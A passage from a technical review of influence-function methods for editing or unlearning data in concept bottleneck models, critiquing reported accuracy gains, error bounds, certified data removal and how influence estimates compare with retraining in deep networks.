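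A more convincing experiment starts with a model that needs repair. The researchers trained a model on partly corrupted bird data, then removed the corruption by editing or by retraining. They tested three kinds of noise separately: wrong species labels on 10% of the images, flips in 10% of the individual concept labels, and flips in 10% of the concepts for some of the images. This comparison includes the original model's score.

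The wrong species labels did the most harm. Lin and colleagues report that the edit raised accuracy from about 0.773 to 0.796 and F1 from about 0.769 to 0.782. In the ten-round version of this test, the edited model's final accuracy was less than 0.002 below the retrained model's. Heavy damping can't explain this result, because an edit that did nothing would have left accuracy at 0.773.

Lin and colleagues say their method "retains over 99% of the recovery gain", but the figures they give don't establish this. The edit gained 0.023, and retraining could have gained up to 0.025, so the edit retained at least about 92% of the gain. To retain 99%, the edited model would have to be within about 0.0002 of the retrained one. The edited model does reach 99% of the retrained model's final accuracy, but the unedited model already reaches 97%.

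Recovering the score is also easier than matching the retrained parameters. A loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so an edit that goes 90% of the way to the retrained parameters removes about 99% of the excess loss. That helps a developer who only wants a more accurate model, but it makes the score a weak test of whether the edit matches retraining. If the edit is meant to remove a withdrawn medical record, the remaining 10% could matter because the model may still reflect that record.

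Another reason for caution about the gain from 0.773 to 0.796 is that wrong species labels damage only f, where influence functions should work best and refitting would be quick and exact. The corrupted concept labels are a better test of g. For these, Lin and colleagues report that the edited model's F1 was within 0.003 of the retrained model's and that performance recovered similarly. But they describe this recovery as smaller, so a difference of 0.003 could be a considerable part of it.

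In all three cases, the researchers knew which labels they had corrupted. Someone with a real dataset would have to find the errors first.

### Larger and repeated edits

Hu and colleagues also varied the size of the edit on the bird data, changing or deleting 1% to 10% of the examples and removing two to twenty concepts. ECBM's F1 was generally about 0.0025 below the retrained model's, though the difference was larger for some concept removals. Lin and colleagues describe the difference as growing slightly as they removed more concepts.

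For randomly chosen examples, the steady difference could mean that the edits stay accurate as they grow, or that F1 hardly responds to them. Removing a random tenth of the images leaves a bird species with about 27 training images instead of 30, which may not change its score much. Removing twenty concepts is a larger change, and the edited model also begins to diverge from the retrained one at that point.

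Errors could accumulate over repeated edits, because each edit starts from a model that is already an approximation. The ten-round experiment described in the section on removing concepts showed no sign of this. The gap between the edited and retrained models stayed small for wrong species labels and steady for corrupted concepts.

Ten small edits can be more accurate than one large edit if the program recomputes the Hessian each time. For example, the mean of 90 zeros and ten ones is 0.1, and removing the ones should bring it to 0.

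| Method | Mean after removing the ten 1s |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 |
| One influence-function edit | 0.01 |
| Ten edits, each with a new Hessian | 0.0011 |
| Retraining | 0 |

The single edit underestimates the change by 10% because its Hessian still includes all ten numbers, while each of the smaller edits underestimates its own change by only about 1%. Ten rounds of editing are therefore not a harder test than a single edit, at least for a quadratic loss.

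Concept removal has another protection against accumulating error. Its formula for g uses the gradient of the whole remaining concept loss, so if one round leaves the parameters away from the minimum, the next round partly corrects them. The formula for deleting examples uses only the gradients of the deleted examples, so it doesn't correct error left by earlier edits. A developer who relies on it for months has more reason to worry that error will accumulate, and ten rounds on one dataset are too few to rule this out. Lin and colleagues advise that very large changes "might still require periodic full retraining".

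### Who has repeated the results

Hu and colleagues presented their method at an ICLR workshop in 2025 and published it in the ICML proceedings the same year. The extension by Lin and colleagues is not an independent replication, since eight of its ten authors also worked on the original paper and it reuses the original retraining scores.

On the skin images, retraining takes about 35 minutes and an edit takes less than half a minute. Training ten models on the original data and ten on the altered data for a replication would take about twelve hours on one graphics card, leaving time to try many levels of damping. The 3% edit would change only about 30 skin images, though, so a replication should choose images likely to affect the results, for instance by correcting the same concept on every lesion of one type. It could also report the unedited model's predictions next to those of the edited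 and retrained models.

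## What can be proved about the error of an edit

Test scores give only a rough comparison of an edited model with a retrained one. A mathematical bound on the distance between them would be more useful, because a developer could compute it without retraining. Hu and colleagues derive such bounds for the concept predictor g under each kind of edit, but as printed they are too loose to show that editing is better than leaving the model unchanged. For simpler models we can prove more, including a guarantee that almost no information about deleted data remains in the model.

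### The bound for the concept predictor

The proof uses the Newton step as a halfway point. One part of the bound covers the distance from the Newton step to the retrained model, and the rest covers the distance from the influence-function edit to the Newton step. Theorem D.6, for wrong concept labels, reads as follows in simplified notation:

‖edited g − retrained g‖ ≤ M G² / [2(σ′ + δ)³] + [1/(σ′ + δ) + 1/(σ + δ)] G

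| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Length of the gradient, at the original g, of the loss terms that the edit removes |
| σ | Smallest curvature of the original loss at the original g |
| σ′ | Smallest curvature of the remaining loss at the same point |
| δ | Strength of the penalty (δ/2)‖g‖² in the training loss |
| M | Limit on how much the Hessian of the remaining loss changes per unit of distance |

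For a quadratic loss, M is zero, so only the second term remains. The paper defines σ and σ′ for losses that already include the penalty, so adding δ counts the penalty twice and makes the bound too small. Here, σ and σ′ are the curvatures without the penalty.

Theorem F.6 gives the same bound for deleting m examples, with G replaced by m times the largest gradient of a single example, so the first term should contain the square of that gradient. The paper squares only m, which must be a misprint, because multiplying the whole loss by ten changes neither model but would divide the printed term by ten.

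The theorems match the edits only loosely. Theorem D.6 covers removing the wrong labels but not adding the corrected ones, which Hu and colleagues omit as similar. The full correction is easier to bound. When the raw concept scores are linear in the parameters, the influence function for a corrected label is the Newton step, so the second term disappears. Theorem E.8 includes this term for removing a concept, but it disappears there too, because the formula in the main text already uses the remaining Hessian.

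### Which assumptions a deep network breaks

The proof assumes that the concept loss is convex in the parameters of g, that its Hessian is Lipschitz (changes at a limited rate), and that training reached the exact minimum. A ResNet-18 violates the first two assumptions and usually the third.

Even a network with two weights can have a non-convex loss. Suppose its output is the product of the weights and the target is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not, whereas a convex loss is never higher between two minima than at them. A penalty doesn't solve the problem. With squared error, removing the negative curvature at (0, 0) requires δ = 1, which makes zero the best value for both weights. With ReLU activations, the gradient can also jump when a unit switches on or off, so no finite M exists.

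The proof also uses the smallest curvature at the original g as a lower bound on the curvature everywhere between g and the retrained model. With cross-entropy, the curvature can fall between the two, and only the δ from the penalty is guaranteed.

Finally, the theorems are about edits that use the exact Hessian, so they apply to CBM-IF, which did worse in the experiments, and not to ECBM with EK-FAC. If EK-FAC misestimates the curvature by 20% in some direction, the edit is off by roughly the same proportion, however little data it removes.

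Hu and colleagues give no bound for the label predictor f, partly because errors in g carry over into its inputs.

### Comparing the bound with no edit

How far from the retrained model would we be if we left g alone? If a loss has curvature of at least a everywhere, its gradient at any point is at least a times the distance to the minimum. At the original g, the gradient of the remaining loss has length G, because it cancels the gradient of the removed part. On the theorem's own assumptions, the unedited model is therefore within

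G/(σ′ + δ)

of the retrained one. This is already one piece of the bound for the edited model, which then adds two more positive pieces. The printed bound is therefore *always* larger than the bound for doing nothing.

The distance between the Newton step and the influence-function step depends on the difference between two inverse Hessians, but the proof adds them. The sum still gives a valid upper bound, since a difference is never longer than the sum of the two lengths, but the bound is loose because the two steps nearly cancel. The formulas here are from the preprint, and the appendix of the conference version may not contain the same sum.

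We can see how much this matters with the three numbers 2, 4 and 9. When we removed the 9, its gradient had length 4 and the curvature fell from 3 to 2.

| Model | True distance from retraining | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Edited, bound as printed | 0.67 | 4/2 + 4/3 = 3.33 |
| Edited, bound with the difference | 0.67 | 4/2 − 4/3 = 0.67 |

### A bound with the difference

The following derivation is not in the paper. Let H be the original Hessian, H′ the Hessian of the remaining loss and D = H − H′ the curvature that the edit removes, with the penalty included in H and H′. Let v be the gradient of the removed part. The Newton step is H′⁻¹v and the influence-function step is H⁻¹v, so the shortfall is

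H′⁻¹v − H⁻¹v = H⁻¹D · (H′⁻¹v)

This is the Newton step multiplied by H⁻¹D, which measures the share of the curvature that the edit removes. In the example, the edit removed one third of the curvature and fell short by the same fraction.

For a quadratic loss, the Newton step reaches the retrained model exactly, so H⁻¹D is the fraction of the gap that remains after an influence-function edit. Let ρ be the largest share of the curvature, in any direction, that came from the deleted examples. The edit leaves at most ρ² of the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) on the remaining data. In the example, ρ² is one ninth. Since ρ is below 1, an exact influence-function edit always improves the fit to the remaining data. The guaranteed improvement is small in cases like the x-ray with the rare implant, where ρ was nearly 0.9.

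For other convex losses we can put the difference into the theorem. If d is the largest curvature of the removed part, the bound becomes

M G² / [2(σ′ + δ)³] + d G / [(σ′ + δ)(σ + δ)]

To see how it grows, suppose we delete a share s of the data. Let no example have a gradient longer than G₁, a curvature above K or a Hessian that changes faster than L, and let the average curvature per example be at least μ in every direction, before and after the deletion. Then:

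| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Unedited model's distance | (G₁/μ) · s/(1 − s) |
| Influence function's distance from the Newton step | (K G₁/μ²) · s²/(1 − s) |
| Newton step's distance from the retrained model | (L G₁²/2μ³) · s²/(1 − s)² |

Deleting 10% of the data instead of 1% multiplies the bound for the unedited model by 11 and the other two bounds by 110 and 121. The advantage of editing therefore shrinks as deletions grow. Hu and colleagues say that their bound grows linearly with the number of deleted examples, but its first term contains the square of that number.

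For the bound to show that editing helps, s must be below about μ/K, even before we count the last row. For logistic regression with features of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.001 per example, K/μ can be about 250, so the deletion must be smaller than 0.4% of the data. The 3% deletions in the experiments would be too large for the bound to show a benefit. Typical edits should do much better than this worst case, but a developer who wants a proof has to rely on the bound or measure the error directly.

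### Why a larger penalty tightens the bound

Hu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the error falls in proportion to 1/δ and that more regularisation therefore makes the edit more accurate. This is true if the same penalty was in the loss when the original model was trained and is still there for the retrained one. But the penalty then changes the retrained model too. For the three numbers, with a penalty of (δ/2)θ²:

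| δ | Original | Edited | Retrained | Error of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.67 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.42 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 97 | 0.15 | 0.0615 | 0.0606 | 0.0009 |

With a penalty of δ = 97, the edit misses only a hundredth of the change that retraining makes, compared with a third when there is no penalty. But the model it approximates is now useless, because the penalty keeps the retrained estimate far from 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

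Damping that a developer adds only when editing the model has the opposite effect. The original and retrained models stay at 5 and 3, but damping of 97 shortens the step so much that the edited model ends at 4.96, an error of 1.96. Putting δ = 97 into the printed bound gives 0.08, so the theorem is false if δ means damping alone. A developer who relies on a bound like this has to train with the penalty from the start and accept any loss of accuracy.

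### Checking an edit with the leftover gradient

A developer can also calculate an upper limit on the distance between an edited model and the retrained model, whatever method was used for the edit. The gradient of the loss on the altered data is zero at the retrained model but usually not at the edited model. The limit is the length of the gradient at the edited model divided by the smallest curvature of the loss.

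In the three-number example, the influence-function edit gives a parameter of 3.67, where the leftover gradient is 1.33 and the remaining curvature is 2. The edited parameter is therefore at most 1.33/2 ≈ 0.67 from the retrained one. The leftover gradient is 4 for the unedited model and 6.67 for the edit with the wrong sign, which gave 6.33. The check would have caught that mistake, because the edit made the gradient larger.

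The check takes one pass over the altered data and needs no retrained model. It works for EK-FAC edits as well as exact ones, because it doesn't depend on how the edited weights were computed. With a convex loss and a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖², the curvature is at least λn. The distance between the edited and retrained weights is therefore at most the norm of the gradient at the edited weights divided by λn.

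The check is weaker for a deep g. A small gradient could mean that the edited model is near a different minimum from the one retraining would reach, or in a flat region far from any minimum. If training stopped early, even a perfect edit might leave a gradient as large as the original model's on the original data. Comparing the gradient of the altered loss before and after the edit is still useful, because if the edit hasn't reduced it, the formula, the scale or the damping is probably wrong.

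### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turn the leftover gradient into a privacy guarantee. Closeness alone is not enough for privacy. They give the example of a linear model in which each training example has an input feature of its own. If an edit leaves a tiny non-zero weight where retraining would leave exactly zero, anyone who sees the weight knows that the example was in the training data. (They accept closeness as a sufficient standard for correcting mislabelled data.)

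Their guarantee has the same form as the definition of untraining in the section on deleting examples, with the same ε and δ. Here δ is a small probability of failure and is unrelated to damping. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a test that flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most 2.73% of edited ones.

The method is for linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression on fixed features. It starts at training time, by adding a random term to the loss:

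Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w

Here w is the list of weights, and b is a list of random numbers drawn once from a normal distribution with standard deviation s_b. The term b·w shifts the weights slightly in a random direction.

To delete someone's data, the developer takes a Newton step using the Hessian of the remaining data. For least-squares regression, this gives exactly the retrained weights, so no noise is needed. For logistic regression, it leaves a nonzero gradient u. The noise b hides u because the edited weights are exactly what retraining would have produced if the noise had been b − u. If u is small compared with s_b, the two noise values are almost equally likely, and an observer can't reliably tell which was drawn.

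To use this, the developer needs an upper limit on the length of u. Guo and colleagues' general limit for logistic regression is 1/[λ²(n − 1)], which has the same weakness as the bound for g. With 30,000 examples and λ = 0.001 it is about 33, although doing nothing leaves a gradient of at most 2. They therefore derive a second limit from the actual data:

γ · ‖X‖ · ‖step‖ · ‖X · step‖

where X is the table of remaining features, ‖X‖ is the most it can stretch any vector, and γ limits how fast the curvature of ℓ changes. They use γ = 1/4 for logistic regression. The smallest valid value is about 0.096, so the limit could be 2.6 times tighter at no cost.

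The noise can hide only a limited amount of error, so the developer adds up the error bounds for successive deletions and must retrain the model from scratch with new noise once the total exceeds s_b·ε/c. The constant c is about 4.4 for a failure probability of 0.0001. With s_b = 10 and ε = 1, the threshold is about 2.3, which allows 228 deletions with a bound of 0.01 each. More noise or a larger λ allows more deletions but lowers accuracy.

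Deleting records in batches saves time but uses the budget faster. The general limit grows with the square of the number of records when they are deleted in a batch, but only linearly when they are deleted one at a time, because a batch uses a single Hessian for the whole change. An implementation that follows the printed algorithm for deletions will leave the penalty out of the Hessian, although the derivation includes it.

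### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tried the method on four datasets:

| Task | Features | One removal | Training again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling digits 3 and 8 apart (MNIST) | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Scene recognition (LSUN) | Network trained on other images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Network trained privately on the same data | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

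On the digits, the data-dependent limit was several orders of magnitude below the general one but still far above the true leftover gradient, so the method retrains much more often than it needs to. The steps were largest for oddly shaped digits and smallest for typical ones, so the examples a model is most likely to have memorised also use the most budget.

For scene recognition, a model that could support more than 10,000 deletions, about 1% of the million training images, had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. I doubt that many developers would accept this loss of accuracy when retraining takes two minutes. About 260 separate removals take as long as one retraining, so if requests can wait until the evening, retraining once a day is simpler, exact and more accurate. Certified removal makes more sense when each request must be handled immediately or the linear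 model is very large.

In the house-number experiment, the features come from private data, so Guo and colleagues trained the feature network with differential privacy, which means adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of trained networks. They then used certified removal for the linear layer, and the ε values of the two parts add up. At a total ε of about 0.1, with support for ten removals, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

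The method doesn't support non-convex losses, so it can't certify an edit to a whole ResNet-18. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) builds on certified removal, but it aims to approximate the predictive performance of retraining, which is a weaker goal than making the edited model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### Using certified removal in a concept bottleneck model

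Certified removal fits most naturally when g consists of linear concept classifiers on a frozen network, as in the design by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. If the network was not trained on the patients' x-rays, a withdrawn record can affect only the classifiers. The classifier for each of the ten knee concepts is a logistic regression with 513 parameters, and the developer can delete the record from all ten with Newton steps. If the network was fine-tuned on the same x-rays, it may still contain information about the record, so certifying the classifiers does not guarantee removal from the whole model.

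The guarantee must cover all the concepts together, since an attacker can look at every classifier. If the ten leftover gradients are equally long, their combined length is √10 times that of one, so the noise must be about 3.2 times as large as for a single concept. For the 112 bird concepts, the same assumption gives a factor of 10.6. In the bird data, deleting one crow's annotations could also change the majority vote for all crows, and the deletion would have to include those changes.

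Certified removal doesn't apply directly to the label predictor f. The method assumes that the remaining examples keep the same features, but editing g changes the concept scores of every x-ray. The deleted record influenced the other patients' old scores, so removing its row from f's training data is not enough.

Refitting f from scratch solves this, because the refit uses only the edited g and the remaining records. If the edited g is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained concept predictor, then the refitted f is nearly indistinguishable from one fitted using the retrained predictor, so f keeps the guarantee without any noise or budget of its own. Certified removal suits f itself only when g was trained entirely on other data, because the concept scores then stay fixed when a patient withdraws.

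## How influence estimates compare with actual retraining in neural networks

The proofs in the previous section assume a convex loss, which a deep concept predictor g does not have. For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on ordinary image classifiers. Researchers delete training examples, retrain the network and compare the result with the influence function's estimate.

Most of these experiments compare a single number, the change in the loss on one test example t. If Δθ is the change in the parameters, the loss on t changes by approximately

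∇L(t) · Δθ

A correct prediction of the change in test loss is weaker evidence than a correct Δθ. Suppose retraining changes two parameters by (1, 0), the estimate is (1, 5) and the test gradient is (1, 0). The estimate gives the correct first-order change in test loss, but an edit based on it would move the second parameter by 5, while retraining leaves that parameter unchanged.

### Deleting one example

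Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression model that had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted changes in the loss on that image closely matched the actual changes.

Their neural network had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the digits. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line. This was a good result for a network that had not converged, but a ResNet-18 has about 4,000 times as many parameters.

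For a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, like the one in a ReLU activation, the influence function considerably overestimated the effects of deletion, because the second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. Replacing the kink with a smooth curve when computing the estimates raised their correlation with the actual effects to 0.95.

### Deleting groups of examples

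An edit often changes many examples at once. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurately influence functions estimate the effect of a group of examples. They used logistic regression or its multi-class version on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they filled many of the groups with examples that had something in common, such as similar feature values or a large influence on the same test example.

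The estimates ranked the groups very well, with a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, between 0.89 and 0.99. But the absolute and relative errors could be large, and the estimates were usually too small. A Newton step was much more accurate on most datasets, so most of the error came from using the old Hessian, as in the example with three numbers.

Why was the ranking so good when the sizes were wrong? For a group of identical examples, Koh and colleagues show that

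Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − h)

where h is the share of the curvature that the group contributes in its own direction. If h is similar for every group, all the estimates are too small by the same factor and the order is correct. If h varies, the order can be wrong. A group with an estimate of 1 and h = 0.1 has a Newton estimate of 1.11, while a group with an estimate of 0.5 and h = 0.8 has one of 2.5. The researchers built artificial data on which the ranking failed in this way, and other data on which the two estimates could have opposite signs. They could not explain why real datasets behaved so much better, and left open whether neural networks would too.

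The influence function can greatly underestimate the effect of even a single deletion, as it did for the x-ray with the rare implant. In linear regression without a penalty, the examples' h values add up to the number of parameters. With half as many parameters as examples, the average h is 0.5, and the influence function predicts only half the true change when an example with that value is deleted.

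*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that ordinary influence functions are often imprecise when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and that they tend to underestimate the effect of deleting examples even in logistic regression. The paper's rescaled version takes little extra computation and predicts these effects significantly better on a range of real datasets. It also detects some data-poisoning attacks that ordinary influence functions miss.

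A ResNet-18 has about 300 parameters for every x-ray in the knee dataset, so a method for models with many parameters is attractive. However, the rescaling corrects for missing curvature but not for the other problems of deep networks.

### Deeper and wider networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) varied the size of the network. They began with the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, because a network for such simple data is small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. After training the network for 60,000 steps, they deleted influential flowers one at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing weights.

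The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes in the test loss was 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.508, and the Hessian was invertible only with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also reduced it.

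They then tried standard image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and deleted the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on each test image. The next table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
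|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The results for ResNet-18 matter most here, because the knee model uses the same design for g. ResNet-18's correlations were positive but low, and they varied considerably with the test image and dataset. Weight decay did not always raise them. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

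On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. The retraining may have contributed to this as much as errors in the estimates did. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs (passes over the data) without deleting any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Deleting one image in 1.2 million probably changes the loss much less, so the comparison mostly measured the effect of extra training.

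The Iris experiment also compared parameters, which is rare in this literature. For each deletion, it measured how far retraining moved the parameters and how far the influence function would have moved them. The two distances differed much more without weight decay than with it. In deeper networks, especially those with more than five layers, the estimate also became worse at identifying which deletions would move the parameters furthest. Even if the distances matched, the estimated change could be in the wrong direction.

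### Doubts about the comparison

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing.

Their experiment differed in that they retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for that layer. With the lower layers frozen, the top layer is a multi-class logistic regression, whose loss is convex however deep the network is. The result is encouraging for concept classifiers on frozen features, but it doesn't show that an edit to every layer of g would be accurate. Epifano and colleagues also found that the estimates became much worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the networks grew.

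Their criticism of the method of comparison is more persuasive. They show two sets of deletions, each with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 between the estimated and true changes. In one set, the estimates follow the true changes closely once rescaled, while in the other many of them are far off. They also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly for the Iris network but jumped sharply for a network trained on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where training first ended. An influence function describes the loss around that minimum, so it can't predict where the network goes after leaving it.

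Epifano and colleagues reasonably conclude that these flawed comparisons do not show influence functions to be inaccurate. But a developer who wants to skip retraining needs evidence that influence functions are accurate, and the comparisons don't provide that either.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of the disagreement by splitting the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts:

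- **Warm start.** The influence function describes what happens near the trained weights, while retraining from scratch starts somewhere else and may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping penalises distance from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence.** If the original training stopped early, continued training also improves the fit to the remaining data, which has nothing to do with the deletion.
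- **Linearisation.** The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Programs only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

We can see four of these in the three numbers 2, 4 and 9. Suppose training stopped early at 6 instead of reaching the mean, 5, and we then delete the 9 using damping of 1. To approximate dividing by the damped curvature, 4, the solver multiplies by the sum of the first four terms of the series ⅛(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …).

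| Calculation | Result | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 3 | |
| Retrain from 6 | 3 | Warm start: 0 |
| Add a penalty for moving away from 6 | 4 | Proximity: 1 |
| Remove the effect of further training | 5 | Non-convergence: 1 |
| Exact influence function | 5.25 | Linearisation: 0.25 |
| Influence function with the unfinished series | 5.30 | Solver: 0.05 |

The warm-start gap is zero because the loss has only one minimum. In a model whose loss has many minima, it can be the most important of the five gaps. Suppose one weight affects only x-ray A and another affects only x-ray B. Both x-rays have a target of 1, and training moves both weights from 0 to 1. If we delete B and retrain from scratch, its weight stays at 0. If we retrain from the trained weights instead, B's weight stays at 1 because the model already fits A perfectly. The influence function also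 leaves it at 1, because the gradient for B is zero, so both methods leave the deleted x-ray memorised.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that the influence function approximates something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Despite the name, for a given deletion it is simply a set of parameters. They come from keeping the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were, while increasing its loss on the deleted example and penalising changes to the weights. With a loss summed over the training examples, the formula is

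PBRF = the θ that minimises Σ D(sᵢ, sᵢ⁰) − L(deleted example) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the trained model, sᵢ⁰ is its raw output on training example i, sᵢ is the output with parameters θ, and δ is the damping. The sum includes the deleted example. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent to the loss curve at the old one:

D(s, s⁰) = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s⁰) − ℓ′(s⁰)(s − s⁰)

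For half the squared error, this is ½(s − s⁰)², which depends only on the new and old predictions because the training label cancels out. The label also cancels for cross-entropy, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. Minimising D therefore amounts to training the network on its own old predictions instead of the original labels.

The trained model fits its own predictions perfectly, so it is the minimum before the deletion, even if the original training stopped early. The PBRF therefore excludes the effect of further training. In the three-number example, the PBRF is the value 5 in the fourth row. We get the influence function by treating the network as linear around θ₀, approximating D with a quadratic curve, and approximating the loss on the deleted data with a straight line.

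If a linear model has converged and there is no damping, the PBRF is the same as the retrained model. For example, starting from the true mean of 5 and deleting the 9 gives exactly 3. The two differ when the network is deep, training is unfinished or the developer uses damping, all of which are normal for g.

### How large the gaps are

Bae and colleagues trained several kinds of network and deleted 20 random examples from each network's training data, one at a time. They measured each gap as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Because output scales differ, the figures in the next table are comparable only within a row.

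| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

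In the neural networks, nearly all the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining comes from warm start, proximity and non-convergence. The networks retrained from scratch had the same initial weights and data order as the original, so the disagreement might have been larger with independent runs.

The tiny linearisation errors are weaker evidence than they seem because, as in the concept model experiments, the table has no row for the unedited model, which might have been just as close to the PBRF after a single deletion. The correlations are better evidence, because an estimate of no change would not correlate with anything. The next table gives the Spearman correlations between the influence estimates of the change in MNIST test loss and three possible standards.

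| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates barely predict the effects of retraining from scratch, but they predict the PBRF fairly well. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 deletions, but the overall pattern is clear. The correlations for retraining are low partly because the deleted examples were chosen at random. Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, deleted the examples with the most estimated influence, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

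Bae and colleagues confirmed in a further experiment that extra training distorts the comparison. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the deleted example, and used the difference as the standard. This raised the Spearman correlation from −0.14 to 0.53 on MNIST and also improved it on three other datasets. A test of an edit against continued training therefore also needs a run that continues on the unaltered data.

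Their results on network size partly contradict those of Basu and colleagues. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth was not strongly related to any of the gaps. Both groups found that weight decay can help. Damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but increases the proximity gap.

Deleting more examples sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. The near-zero linearisation errors for single deletions therefore don't carry over to the 3% edits in the concept model experiments.

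### A good ranking can come with the wrong parameters

The experiments so far tested different things, and none of them directly tested whether an edit gives the parameters that retraining would.

| Study | What it compared | Where retraining started |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Loss on a test example | For the neural network, the trained weights |
| Koh and colleagues, group deletions | Predictions and losses | Unimportant, since the optimum is unique |
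| Basu and colleagues | Loss on a test example; on Iris, also how far the parameters moved | Trained weights |
| Epifano and colleagues | Ranking of changes in test loss | Trained weights |
| Bae and colleagues | Loss on test examples; distance between outputs | Both scratch and trained weights |

A correlation ignores scale. Suppose deleting each of three x-rays on its own raises a patient's test loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the estimates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. The estimates correctly identify the x-ray that matters most, but an edit based on them would make only a tenth of the necessary change.

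This explains how influence functions can help find bad data but be unreliable for editing. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images, then checked the images in order of estimated influence. Checking the first 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Koh and Liang had similar success finding mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. In both cases a person checks each example, so a poor estimate wastes time but doesn't damage the model.

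Bae and colleagues make the same point in defence of influence functions. They argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples does not require matching retraining, so the PBRF can be the standard instead. Editing is different because the developer uses the estimated parameters themselves. If a medical record is withdrawn, the developer needs a model that never depended on it. The PBRF starts from a model that did, and in the example with x-rays A and B it keeps the deleted x-ray's weight at 1, so an edit can match the PBRF perfectly and still fail to remove the record.

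For a corrected concept label, the PBRF might be a reasonable goal in its own right. A fresh run can change hundreds of unrelated grades, and a developer who corrects a few bone-spur labels may prefer a model that changes its predictions only where the correction matters. The formula for this case needs an extra term, the loss on the corrected label. But if g has already learned to classify artefacts as spurs on many other x-rays, the PBRF also tends to preserve those errors, except where the correction is strong enough to change them.

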